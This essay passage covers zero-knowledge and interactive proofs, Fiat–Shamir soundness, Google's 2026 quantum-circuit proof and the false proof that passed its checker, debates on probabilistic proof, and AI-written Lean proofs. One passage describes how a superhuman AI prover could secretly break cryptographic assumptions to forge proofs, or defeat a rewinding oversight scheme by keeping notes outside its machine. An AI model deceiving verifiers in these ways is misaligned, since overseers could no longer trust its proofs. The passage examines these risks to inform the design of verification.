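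Cryptographers disagree about how much this attack matters. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but expects no practical break from it, because the circuits are still highly contrived. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is harsher, calling the kind of ideal model behind these proofs "bogus" because such models can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. The risk depends largely on who writes the circuit. A dishonest prover has little opportunity to use the attack if a bank and its auditors have fixed the circuit in advance, but the reader has to consider it if the prover supplies both the program and the proof, as someone submitting a computer-generated result might. One defence is to accept only circuits too shallow to compute the hash function, though this excludes many useful computations.

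Other researchers have tried to do without the random oracle. Suppose the prover in the colouring protocol makes its commitments for all rounds at once. If the graph has no three-colouring, the prover can pass the checks for only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of edges, and its commitments determine which ones. To cheat, it must find commitments whose hash gives one of those lists. A family of hash functions is correlation-intractable for a given protocol if no efficient program can find such commitments for a randomly chosen member of the family. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian completed a line of work by several groups by constructing a family that gives non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP. Its security rests on the assumption that certain systems of linear equations are hard to solve when each equation contains a small random error.

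In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang used a stronger form of the same assumption to prove the transform sound for the original layer-by-layer protocol. This is compatible with the 2025 attack, because the original protocol has no hidden input and is sound against provers with unlimited power. The technique doesn't cover Micali's proofs, because Kilian's root is so short that many different texts share it, and so it doesn't determine which questions would expose a lie. The main argument that Micali's proofs are sound still relies on the random oracle.

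### Must a proof be transferable?

Philosophers of mathematics have argued about the same issue outside cryptography. Mathematicians don't accept a randomised primality test, such as the one Babai and Moran defended, as a proof that a number is prime. Fallis (2002) concluded in *Response to “What Is the Goal of Proof?”* that perhaps no epistemic goal of mathematicians satisfactorily explains why they reject it. The goal of certainty, for example, can't explain it, because mathematicians accept proofs that are incomplete or too long for anyone to be certain of.

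Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a competent reader can become convinced just by considering its steps, without knowing how the author produced them. An author who has run the Miller–Rabin primality test can publish the 100 random numbers she used, but readers can't see that they were random. Up to a quarter of the possible choices fail to expose a composite number, and an author might have picked 100 of those. Transferability matters more to a community than to an individual. If all the evidence is public, mathematicians can catch old mistakes when standards of rigour rise, and nobody has to rely on anyone's authority.

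Easwaran considered replacing the author's random numbers with a fixed public list, such as digits of π. He objected that the author could choose the number being tested to suit the list, at least where a theorem needs only one prime out of many candidates. The Fiat–Shamir method addresses this objection by having the author compute the test values from a hash of the candidate itself. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, a composite number passes 100 such tests with probability at most 2^(−200). An author who tried 2^80 composite candidates would then find one that passes with probability at most 2^(−120). The reader no longer has to trust the author, but must believe that the hash function isn't related to primality in a way that helps composites pass. Anyone can examine that assumption, but nobody has proved it, so a mathematician who wants proofs from accepted axioms may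 still reject the result.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argued that readers need not reproduce the author's steps. Readers already fill the gaps in ordinary proofs in different ways. Some check that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying, and others compare decimals. Similarly, an author can write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and invite readers to run the primality test with their own random numbers. The numbers the author used are a historical detail that readers don't need, like the author's first failed attempt at a lemma.

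Jackson's reply works for primality because the test needs no prover. In the chess example, every reader who doubted the result would have to question a machine that can evaluate an exponentially large sum. Easwaran compares randomised proofs to scientific experiments, which others can repeat but can't verify by reading the report, and some experiments are too expensive to repeat.

Fallis returned to the question in 2011, agreeing that the community's goals matter but denying that transferability explains why mathematicians reject randomised proofs completely. Actual practice is also looser than Easwaran's criterion. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained gaps and some incorrect statements, which several groups of mathematicians spent years repairing, yet the community credits him with the proof. His readers couldn't have convinced themselves from the pages alone,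 but they could see the whole argument and where it needed work. A reader can check a Fiat–Shamir file in full, but if the check fails, the file doesn't help her repair the underlying argument.

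## What the verifier still has to trust

A Fiat–Shamir file can pass every check and still mislead, because its soundness bound depends on four main conditions that the file itself can't establish.

- Randomness: the prover must be unable to predict the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the verifier in the graph protocol takes its coins and shuffles from a generator with a 32-bit seed. A lying prover can try all 4.3 billion seeds until one reproduces the first shuffled graph. It then knows every later toss, and no number of rounds will expose it.
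- The program: soundness theorems describe an abstract verifier, but a real one is code that other code compiled and that a chip runs. A mistake at any of these levels can make it accept what the abstract verifier would reject.
- The hardness assumption: an argument, unlike a proof, is sound only while the prover can't solve some problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash.
- The statement: the formula has to express the question the verifier cares about. If a university leaves one course out of its enrolment data, the prover can correctly prove that a timetable exists, and students on that course may still have two exams at once.

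### A hidden attack on elliptic curves

At the end of March 2026, Google Quantum AI published a zero-knowledge proof in which all four conditions mattered. The proof concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which works like Schnorr's protocol but uses points on a curve instead of numbers modulo p. Any two points can be added to give a third. A private key is a number x, and the public key is a fixed point added to itself x times. On a 256-bit curve, an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps to recover x by the best established method. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do it quickly, so the practical question is how large that computer would have to be.

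Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, claimed to have circuits that need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Logical qubits are a quantum computer's error-corrected memory, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine its running time. The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. But Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported estimates could also do harm by undermining public confidence in cryptocurrencies, so the team published a proof instead of the circuits.

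The proof covers one subroutine, which adds two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Google wrote a program that reads a secret circuit, simulates it on 9,024 inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, the kind of tool that macroLean uses, then produced evidence that this program had run successfully on a circuit with a published hash. Google did this for two circuits. One uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

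The program generates its test inputs by hashing the circuit, much as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. A circuit that fails on 1 per cent of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability 0.99^9024, or about 2^(−131), so a prover is very unlikely to find one that passes even in 2^80 attempts. But a circuit that fails on one input in 1,000 passes about once in 8,300 attempts, and a prover could make that many in private, changing an irrelevant detail of the circuit each time to get new test inputs. The tests therefore support the claim that the circuit is right on about 99 per cent of inputs, but not on all of them. This is enough for Shor's algorithm, which tolerates an addition circuit that works on most inputs.

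The proof does not cover the headline estimates of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and a running time of minutes. These depend on further assumptions, including that one physical operation in 1,000 goes wrong and that the control system reacts within 10 microseconds. With 50 per cent extra time allowed per gate, 70 million gates would take 18 minutes and 90 million would take 23. If the reaction time were 100 microseconds, the same circuits would need three to four hours. The proof also does not cover the step from one addition to the whole attack, which relies on published reasoning about how many additions Shor's algorithm needs.

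Cryptographers discussed the proof on a mailing list within days. Simon (2026) started the thread, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, by asking whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Jeffrey Burdges guessed, without having checked, that the tests varied only one of the two points and so revealed little about how Google had chosen and handled the other.

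### An accepted proof of a false claim

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a competing proof, described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The proof claimed that a hidden circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have been far better than Google's circuit, and Google's verification code accepted it. The claim was false, since the circuit contained about 6 million Toffoli gates and parts of it could not have run on a quantum computer.

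The virtual machine had worked correctly, since Google's program had run on the hidden input and reported those numbers. The faults were in the program. A specially prepared input could make it miscount the gates and accept steps that are impossible on quantum hardware. Until Google corrected the program, an accepted file showed only that its maker had either a good circuit or a way to exploit the faults. The cryptography could not distinguish the two cases, so readers who believed Google were relying on its reputation.

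According to Trail of Bits, the faults did not affect Google's scientific claims, and the record for the second version of the paper by Babbush and colleagues notes the correction. Trail of Bits found the faults only because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the circuit secret, but outsiders have to be able to examine the program that checks it. Even then, in the firm's view, such systems still require trust, but shift it from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and proof systems.

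### Open circuits

The secret stopped mattering much in June 2026, when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with slightly more qubits than Google's and fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also published his code, so anyone can check the numbers without trusting Google or its program, by counting the gates, choosing new test inputs or writing a second simulator.

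An open contest used Google's public checking software to score circuits by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that more than 100 contributors cut the score by 86 per cent over about two months. The contest's score is less than half of Google's, but its organisers caution that Google used different interfaces and counting conventions.

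| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Published circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits (false claim) | 1,164 | 0 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Open contest | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |

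Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded "We should just publish openly", according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Gidney thought that announcing a hidden solution had drawn attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists helps researchers. A zero-knowledge proof can't prevent this, because it reveals that the claim is true, and here that was already a useful hint.

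The open circuits confirm only what Google had proved. They don't include error correction either, so the estimates of physical qubits and running time still depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

### When the prover breaks codes

Google's proof also depends on the kind of cryptography that Google says is vulnerable to quantum computers. The final file uses Groth16, which produces very short arguments that are sound only if discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve are hard to compute. A quantum computer of the kind Google describes could therefore forge such files. Groth16 also needs a setup, in which someone uses secret numbers to compute public parameters and then destroys the secrets. Babbush and colleagues warn that an attacker who recovered secrets of this kind with a quantum computer would have a backdoor they could reuse on an ordinary computer. OpenZeppelin (2026),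 discussing Google's paper, notes that many zero-knowledge systems in commercial use rely on elliptic curves.

In the autumn of 2026 several preprints claimed that ordinary computers, too, could find elliptic-curve discrete logarithms faster than anyone had thought. Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others at Bochum gave an algorithm that uses random choices. For a curve over a field whose prime has b bits, its expected running time is

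2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))),

whereas the best general methods take about 2^(b/2) steps. The new bound is subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than b. All the same, it may be useless for keys of practical size. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, with logarithms to base 2, a 256-bit curve would take about 2^152 steps, far more than the 2^128 of the old methods. The new algorithm would win only for keys of more than 65,536 bits.

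The constant is unknown. The work builds on claims, still under independent review, that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any method can solve certain logic problems. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's preprint gives no constant. According to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the elliptic-curve results are unreviewed and include no estimate of the computation needed to attack P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

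On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University added a version without random choices, which also assumes OpenAI's construction. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"), worked through its procedure for P-256. One stage of exhaustive search alone required far more computation than the standard attack, so he saw no reason to lower the usual security estimate, though he would not rule out faster variants. Liu, Zhang and Ren state that Lean has checked all their theorems, but Kanno could not confirm this from public material.

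Governments have reacted cautiously. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, while the NSA and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement.

Changing to another assumption helps only if the new one holds up better. The leading replacements for elliptic curves rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Peikert and Shiehian's hash functions rely on equations with small errors, which belong to the same family of problems. Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of this mathematics, and that the company was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Cryptographers who examined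 the finding told Fortune that it was very far from a practical attack, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, extends the elliptic-curve method to some lattice problems. It has not been peer reviewed, relies on the same unreviewed theorem and identifies no practical key size at which the attack would be worthwhile.

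Hash-based systems avoid both kinds of problem, but some of them have relied on a different unproved claim. They follow Kilian's plan, in which the prover commits to a long table and the verifier looks up a few entries. An honest prover's table lists the values of a low-degree polynomial, so it is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. The code's rate ρ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of entries. Researchers have proved that, roughly speaking, a bad table passes each look-up with probability at most √ρ. Many designers assumed the true figure was close to ρ. With a rate of 1/4, an error of 2^(−128) takes 128 look-ups under the proven bound but only 64 under the assumed one, so the assumption roughly halves the size of the file.

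In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and separately Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, refuted the strongest versions of this conjecture. Their results didn't provide a way to forge proofs in a working system. The proven figure still holds, and some weaker conjectures remain unrefuted. But a system that relied on a refuted version no longer has a justification for its stated error. The conjecture concerned which tables exist, not the prover's computing power, so its failure matters even if the verifier asks its questions live and the hash function is perfect.

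The sum-check protocol and the layer-by-layer protocol make no cryptographic assumptions. Their error bounds come from limits on how many roots a polynomial can have, so no discovery in codebreaking can weaken them. This is a considerable advantage when the prover may be better at codebreaking than any human. People trust a cryptographic assumption largely because experts have attacked it for years without success and would probably have published any attack that worked. A superhuman prover might find an attack they missed, keep it secret, and use it to forge proofs that look just like honest ones.

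An attack discovered later does less damage, because the prover has to break the assumption before it can forge anything. A file remains good evidence if it can be shown to date from before the attack was possible. But if the prover is superhuman, nobody else may know when the attack became possible.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that it is prudent to rely on cryptographic assumptions when checking powerful AI systems. They instead have the verifier control the machine on which the prover runs and reset it between questions, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. This needs no cryptography and is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power. However, the verifier must trust the reset, because a prover that can keep notes outside the machine can again adapt its answers to earlier questions.

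A verifier with enough storage can also avoid cryptography by receiving the whole PCP instead of a hash of it. Other people can then copy the proof and check it with their own coin tosses.

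## Whether a convinced verifier knows, and what it fails to understand

If the coins are random, the program is correct and the formula expresses the right question, a verifier that accepts a claim is practically certain of something it can't explain. An argument with three premises makes this gap between certainty and explanation precise.

1. A verifier that has accepted a claim in a sound protocol is justified in believing it.
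2. A zero-knowledge conversation gives the verifier no ability it lacked before, apart from what follows from the truth of the claim.
3. Anyone who comes to understand why a claim is true gains some further ability, such as reconstructing the reason or handling a similar case.
4. A verifier can therefore be justified in believing a claim without understanding why it is true.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the conversation didn't give the verifier understanding, and premise 1 supplies the justification. The argument assumes that the verifier didn't already understand the claim.

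### Error, luck and lotteries

After 100 rounds the graph protocol has a soundness error of 2^(−100), about one in 10^30. Philosophers have discussed whether such odds are good enough for mathematical knowledge, but mostly for randomised computations that need no prover. Don Fallis opened the debate in 1997 with *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof*, in which he asked what conventional proofs do for knowledge that probabilistic proofs can't.

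His main example was a chemical computation, which Easwaran describes step by step. The task is to show that a network of one-way streets has no route that passes through every junction exactly once. A mathematician picks a pair of DNA sequences for each junction, and for each street she makes strands that link to those of the junctions at its two ends. She mixes many copies together, so that they join into long strands representing routes, and then removes every strand that has the wrong length or misses a junction. Any remaining strand represents a route of the kind she is looking for. If none remain, either no such route exists or the mixture failed to form it, and she can make that failure as unlikely as she likes by using more copies. Suppose the chance of failing to form an existing route is one in a billion, and she initially thought such a route was as likely to exist as not. If she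 finds no strands left, the probability that a route exists is then at most one in a billion.

In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to think that conventional proofs are not indispensable for acquiring knowledge. He wrote that results confirmed by probabilistic proofs ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal.

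Part of his case is that deductive methods can be less reliable in practice. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) compares Michael Rabin's primality test, the one Easwaran discusses, with dividing a number n by everything up to its square root. Fallis argues that trial division needs far more calculations and so leaves more room for mistakes. But most of those mistakes couldn't make a composite number look prime. If a composite n has only one divisor in the range, only the division by that divisor matters. A better reason to think Rabin's test more reliable is that it has to fail many times over to pass a composite number. Suppose a machine makes an undetected error in one test in a million. Trial division then passes this n with probability one in a million. With twenty random numbers, Rabin's test passes it with probability of about one in a trillion, because each of the twenty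 must either fail to reveal that n is composite, which happens at most a quarter of the time, or be tested incorrectly.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A message on the same mailing list, *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics*, points out that repetition removes random faults but not systematic ones, since a checker with a built-in error will make it again. A soundness error of 2^(−100) covers only the chance that the verifier's random choices lead it to accept a false claim. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the verifier's program has a serious fault, that is a far greater reason for doubt.

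Long human proofs can also be wrong, but their chance of error has no known bound. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Fallis also recalls two groups of topologists who announced contradictory results, and nobody could find a mistake in either proof. Small risks can add up because theorems rest on other theorems. If a theorem depends on 1,000 results, each with a 2^(−100) chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is still below one in 10^27. If each has a one in 1,000 chance instead, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent.

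Another objection is that a proof must exclude error in principle. A deduction without mistakes guarantees its conclusion, while a randomised test can mislead even when carried out perfectly. Fallis agrees that this would explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, but finds the explanation unsatisfying because he would have expected excluding error in principle to have some actual benefit. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, suggests one. Mathematicians correct themselves, and given enough time they can turn a proof with repairable mistakes into a correct one, which guarantees its theorem. Repeating a randomised test never provides that guarantee, although nobody can be sure when the last mistake in a proof has been corrected.

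The objection does not apply to Ilango's single-message proofs, because none of them can support a false claim. Premise 1 then holds without error, but premise 2 holds only in his weaker sense of zero knowledge.

Fallis (1998), in *More on probabilistic proof*, answered an objection from Neil Tennant, who held that probabilistic evidence is simply inferior to deduction. Another message in the exchange, *More on pobabilistic proof*, argues that scientists need deductive proofs of their mathematics so that they can blame the hypothesis when an experiment contradicts a prediction. This practical reason carries little weight when the chance of error is 2^(−100), because a faulty instrument would be a far more likely explanation than faulty mathematics.

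Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose Rabin's test lets someone know that n is prime. She also knows that a prime passes the test with every number. So for any number b that she hasn't tried, she can deduce that n would pass with b. But she has only the odds to go on, like someone holding a lottery ticket. Most epistemologists deny that anyone can know from the odds alone that a particular ticket will lose. A person who knew it could say so flatly and throw the ticket away. Hamami concludes that if she doesn't know n would pass with b, we shouldn't say she knows n is prime.

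The same reasoning applies to interactive proofs. A verifier that has accepted that no 30-slot timetable exists can deduce that a randomly drawn arrangement sealed in an envelope has a clash, but here too its only evidence is probabilistic.

Easwaran had noticed that a lottery ticket holder would expect to lose even if she held the winning ticket, whereas Rabin's test would almost certainly have exposed n if n were composite. Hamami accepts this for the claim about n but not for the deduced claim about b, which the tester would believe even if b did expose n. But his standard is demanding. He groups such claims with "the ice cubes have melted", said by someone who left them in the sun hours ago, which most people would count as knowledge. Alexander Paseau has defended the view that probabilistic methods can give mathematical knowledge, and in *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*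 he relates the dispute to different ideas of what a deductive science is.

Premise 1 is only that the verifier is justified, so it holds in either case. Similarly, a lottery ticket holder who doesn't know that she will lose is still justified in not spending the prize before the draw.

### What the definition counts as knowledge

The online textbook chapter *Proofs and algorithms* opens with Shafi Goldwasser's remark, "Let's not try to define knowledge, but try to define zero-knowledge." The definition she helped write concerns what a verifier can compute. Jeremy Kun's *zero knowledge definitions and theory* (2016) distinguishes knowledge in this sense from information, which is the number of essential bits in a message. The factors of a public 600-digit number contain no information, because the number already determines them, but they may add greatly to the verifier's knowledge. A list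 of random bits contains a lot of information but adds nothing to what the verifier can compute, since it can toss coins itself.

Justin Bledin, one of the few philosophers to have written at length about these protocols, illustrates the point with a cat and a mouse in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science* (2007). The cat wants to prove that a path connects the north and south gates of its maze, without showing the path. It drops the mouse at a random spot, the mouse names a gate at random, and the cat has to lead it there. If no path connects the gates, each spot leads to only one of them, so the cat fails half the time.

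The mouse leaves with a collection of walks through the maze. Bledin stresses that these may be valuable and might even join up into a complete path. They don't violate zero knowledge because the mouse could have gathered similar walks alone, by entering at random gates and wandering. Premise 2 therefore allows the verifier to gain new facts, as long as it could have got them without the prover. The cat can also reduce what the mouse learns by blindfolding it until they are near the gate.

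The exception for "what follows from the truth of the claim" is also larger than it looks. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then …", and a verifier convinced of the hypothesis can accept all their conclusions. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast primality test that uses no random numbers and is always correct if a generalised version of the hypothesis holds. Anyone could already run the test, but a verifier convinced of the generalised hypothesis would be justified in trusting its answers. The simulator definition doesn't count this gain because it compares what can be computed, not what the verifier is justified in believing.

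The claim may also contain more than the theorem of interest. For example, it may state a maximum length for a hidden proof, and a low maximum might encourage an expert to look for that proof. Feige, Fiat and Shamir observe in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* that an ordinary zero-knowledge proof still reveals one bit, that the claim is true, and they show how to withhold even that. With their method, a prover could convince others that it had settled Fermat's Last Theorem without revealing whether it had a proof or a counterexample.

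These cases don't refute premise 2, but they mean that the ability in premise 3 that marks understanding must be one that a person doesn't get merely by learning that the claim is true.

### Whether such a conversation is a proof

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson distinguishes three ideas of mathematical proof. The first is an explanation that makes any willing and able mathematician certain of a statement and ideally helps her understand it. The second is a sequence of formal deductions from axioms. The third, which he thinks philosophers have neglected, is any process that can end in a certain way if and only if the statement is true. Strictly, the third definition excludes his own example, the graph protocol, because a lucky prover can get a false claim accepted, so the definition needs the qualification "except with small probability".

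*Challenging epistemology* (Bledin, 2008) examines what zero-knowledge proofs can teach philosophers about mathematical knowledge, and concludes that they aren't mathematical proofs. Bledin considers several lessons that others might draw from them: that a theory of mathematical knowledge must allow for interaction, that it must allow for probabilistic evidence, and that a proof is whatever can persuade. According to a reviewer, he considers such lessons "either vintage or misleading".

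This has some merit. Mathematicians have always questioned each other at the blackboard, and philosophers were discussing probabilistic evidence in mathematics before 1985. Defining proof by persuasion would also make a clever fraud count as proof. Bledin goes on to argue that complexity theorists and mathematicians differ considerably in their concepts and in what they accept as grounds for belief. Even so, he doubts that theoretical computer science needs a theory of knowledge separate from that of mathematics.

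His conclusion leaves the four-step argument intact, because premise 1 says only that a protocol justifies belief, whether or not it counts as a proof. The property behind premise 2 was new in 1985. People had long known that someone could be convinced without understanding, but they had no theorem showing that a conversation could convey the truth of a claim and nothing else. Logicians have since tried to describe this kind of conviction formally. In *A logic of interactive proofs*, Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021) use justification logic, in which each belief comes with the reason for holding it. Their system has two agents and negligible error probabilities, and it yields a new definition of zero knowledge.

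Fortnow, who helped create the single-prover protocols of 1989, also sees a gap between such conversations and proofs. In *Proofs Still Not Dead*, a reply to Bledin's essay, Fortnow (2008) says he does not object to chance or interaction, since he learns every proof by interacting with a person or a paper. He objects that nobody can savour these proofs or share them. A reader can take in a traditional proof at many levels of detail, like a Shakespeare play, but an interactive proof works only at the level of pure logic. He compares this to explaining the *Mona Lisa* by listing its pixels. The verifier learns that the painting exists but may have no idea what it looks like.

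### Understanding as something one can test

Fallis accepts in *Probabilistic proofs* that high certainty alone doesn't make a method equal to proof, because conventional proofs may have other benefits. Understanding is an obvious candidate. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills analysed it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can explain why in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in a similar case. On this view premise 3 is true almost by definition. For example, a person who sees that the ring of six points is in one piece and the two triangles are in two can immediately tell a ring of eight points from two squares, but a verifier that knows only that the first two graphs differ needs another conversation with the prover.

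Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, describe understanding as a grasp of how pieces of information fit together and explain one another. On this view, abilities are a sign of understanding, and someone might understand something without having the ability, for instance because she can't put what she grasps into words. Premise 3 is then open to doubt, but we can still argue for the conclusion from the definition of zero knowledge.

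Suppose Alice reads a record of a conversation and writes down why the claim is true, and an examiner marks her answer. The record may be real or come from the simulator, but either way the claim is true and Alice knows it. If she passed noticeably more often with real records, she and the examiner together could tell real records from simulated ones, which zero knowledge rules out if both work in polynomial time. Alice could therefore have done just as well with a record she made herself by running the simulator. In perfect zero knowledge, the two kinds of record have exactly the same probabilities, so she would gain any insight equally often from either kind, even a private insight that no examiner could detect.

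Alice may still work out the reason herself, and being sure the claim is true may encourage her to try. She will probably succeed for graphs with six points. The argument is persuasive when the reason is too hard for her to find alone.

A verifier can learn a little from an interactive proof that is not zero-knowledge. In the sum-check example, the hint about x₁ was a fact about the solutions, but it did not explain why there are four. When the claim is that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the verifier does not get even this hint, because it could have deduced from the claim that the first polynomial equals 0 at both 0 and 1. The polynomial's other values may be new to the verifier, but they have no obvious meaning.

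A full written proof, with no interaction or hidden witness, can also fail to show a reader why its result is true. Fallis points out that mathematicians accept trial division as proof that a number is prime, though it gives little insight into why. He concludes that they value understanding but don't require it, so its absence can't disqualify probabilistic proofs. A commenter on Fortnow's post argued that people can appreciate a published proof as a work of art largely because it is imprecise and leaves them to fill in the steps. A proof written out in full symbolic detail would be tedious to read, even for an elementary result.

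Some true claims may also have no illuminating reason behind them. Perhaps the only reason a particular set of exams doesn't fit into 30 slots is that every one of an enormous number of arrangements happens to fail. If so, a verifier that accepts this claim isn't missing an explanation, because none exists.

### Understanding the method and trusting an expert

One might reply that the verifier does understand something important, namely why the protocol can't be fooled. A person who runs the graph protocol can spot a flawed version of it, devise a similar protocol for another problem, or explain why a lying prover has to guess. These abilities count as real understanding by the standard of premise 3.

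But she understands why she should believe the claim, not why it is true. Similarly, someone who knows how a barometer works understands why a falling reading is a sign of bad weather, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. She also had this understanding before the conversation began, since the soundness argument is the same for every pair of graphs and so can't explain what makes this pair different.

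A convinced verifier, like someone who learns a theorem from an expert, can be justified in believing a claim without being able to reconstruct the reason for it. But the person who learns from an expert relies on the expert's honesty and competence, usually judged by past performance. A good record on questions that others can check may be a poor guide to questions that nobody else can answer, and an expert who plans to lie only once can have a perfect record until then. The verifier relies instead on the soundness bound, which covers a single claim even if the prover has no record and is trying to deceive her.

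Conversation with an expert can provide some of the same protection. Aaronson remarks that unexpected questions often show quickly whether a seminar speaker knows the subject. He also cites Stuart Shieber's comparison of interactive proofs with the Turing test, in which a person questions a hidden partner to judge whether it is intelligent. That test also uses interaction, can be passed by luck, and assumes that the machine isn't secretly getting a human's help. But no theorem limits how often an unintelligent program would pass.

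The verifier still relies on some testimony. Few users of a protocol have followed its soundness proof, and fewer have inspected the program and the chip, so they trust the mathematicians and engineers who have. But this testimony is about a method that is the same for every claim, so critics can examine the method thoroughly once, and the people who vouch for it need not have a stake in any particular result. Anyone who hears about the result second-hand must also trust the verifier. Easwaran notes that mathematicians accept expert testimony when they decide what to work on, but not as an argument in a published paper.

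An honest expert has one advantage over a zero-knowledge prover because the listener can ask why a claim is true. The answer may also reveal that they meant different things by it. If the university has left a course out of its data, a student may notice when they see the finished timetable or hear how the registrar found it. A verifier in a zero-knowledge proof sees nothing that would reveal the omission.

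## AI mathematics accepted because a program checked it

In 2026 mathematicians began to accept formal proofs that nobody had read from beginning to end, although every step was there to read. They relied on a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

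### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose t is a proof of "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", and h is a proof that n is divisible by 4. Then t(h) is a proof that n is even. A small part of Lean called the kernel confirms this by checking that h has the type t takes as input. If h were instead a proof that n is divisible by 3, the types would not match and the kernel would reject t(h). Long proofs consist of many such steps. The program that finds them does not need to be reliable, because the kernel checks what it produces.

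A Lean file is therefore a witness in the sense of the first section. The verifier uses no randomness and tolerates no error, and anyone can repeat the check, so the file avoids the problems of passing on a transcript. The drawback is length, because the kernel has to process every step, whereas a PCP verifier reads a few dozen bits. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to examine its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

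Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish it, with no time to think about any of the lines. A reader can therefore have the whole proof on her computer and understand as little of it as the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a given formula. The formula is made of brackets joined by "and", each with at most three variables or negated variables joined by "or". Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Researchers already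 had methods that take about 1.31^n steps, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The hypothesis is that there is some number δ above 0, possibly tiny, such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(δn) steps. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) steps would refute it, because n/log n eventually falls below δn for every δ above 0.

Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to show that other problems have no fast algorithm. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Theorems that assume the hypothesis would remain true if it failed, but they would no longer rule out fast algorithms.

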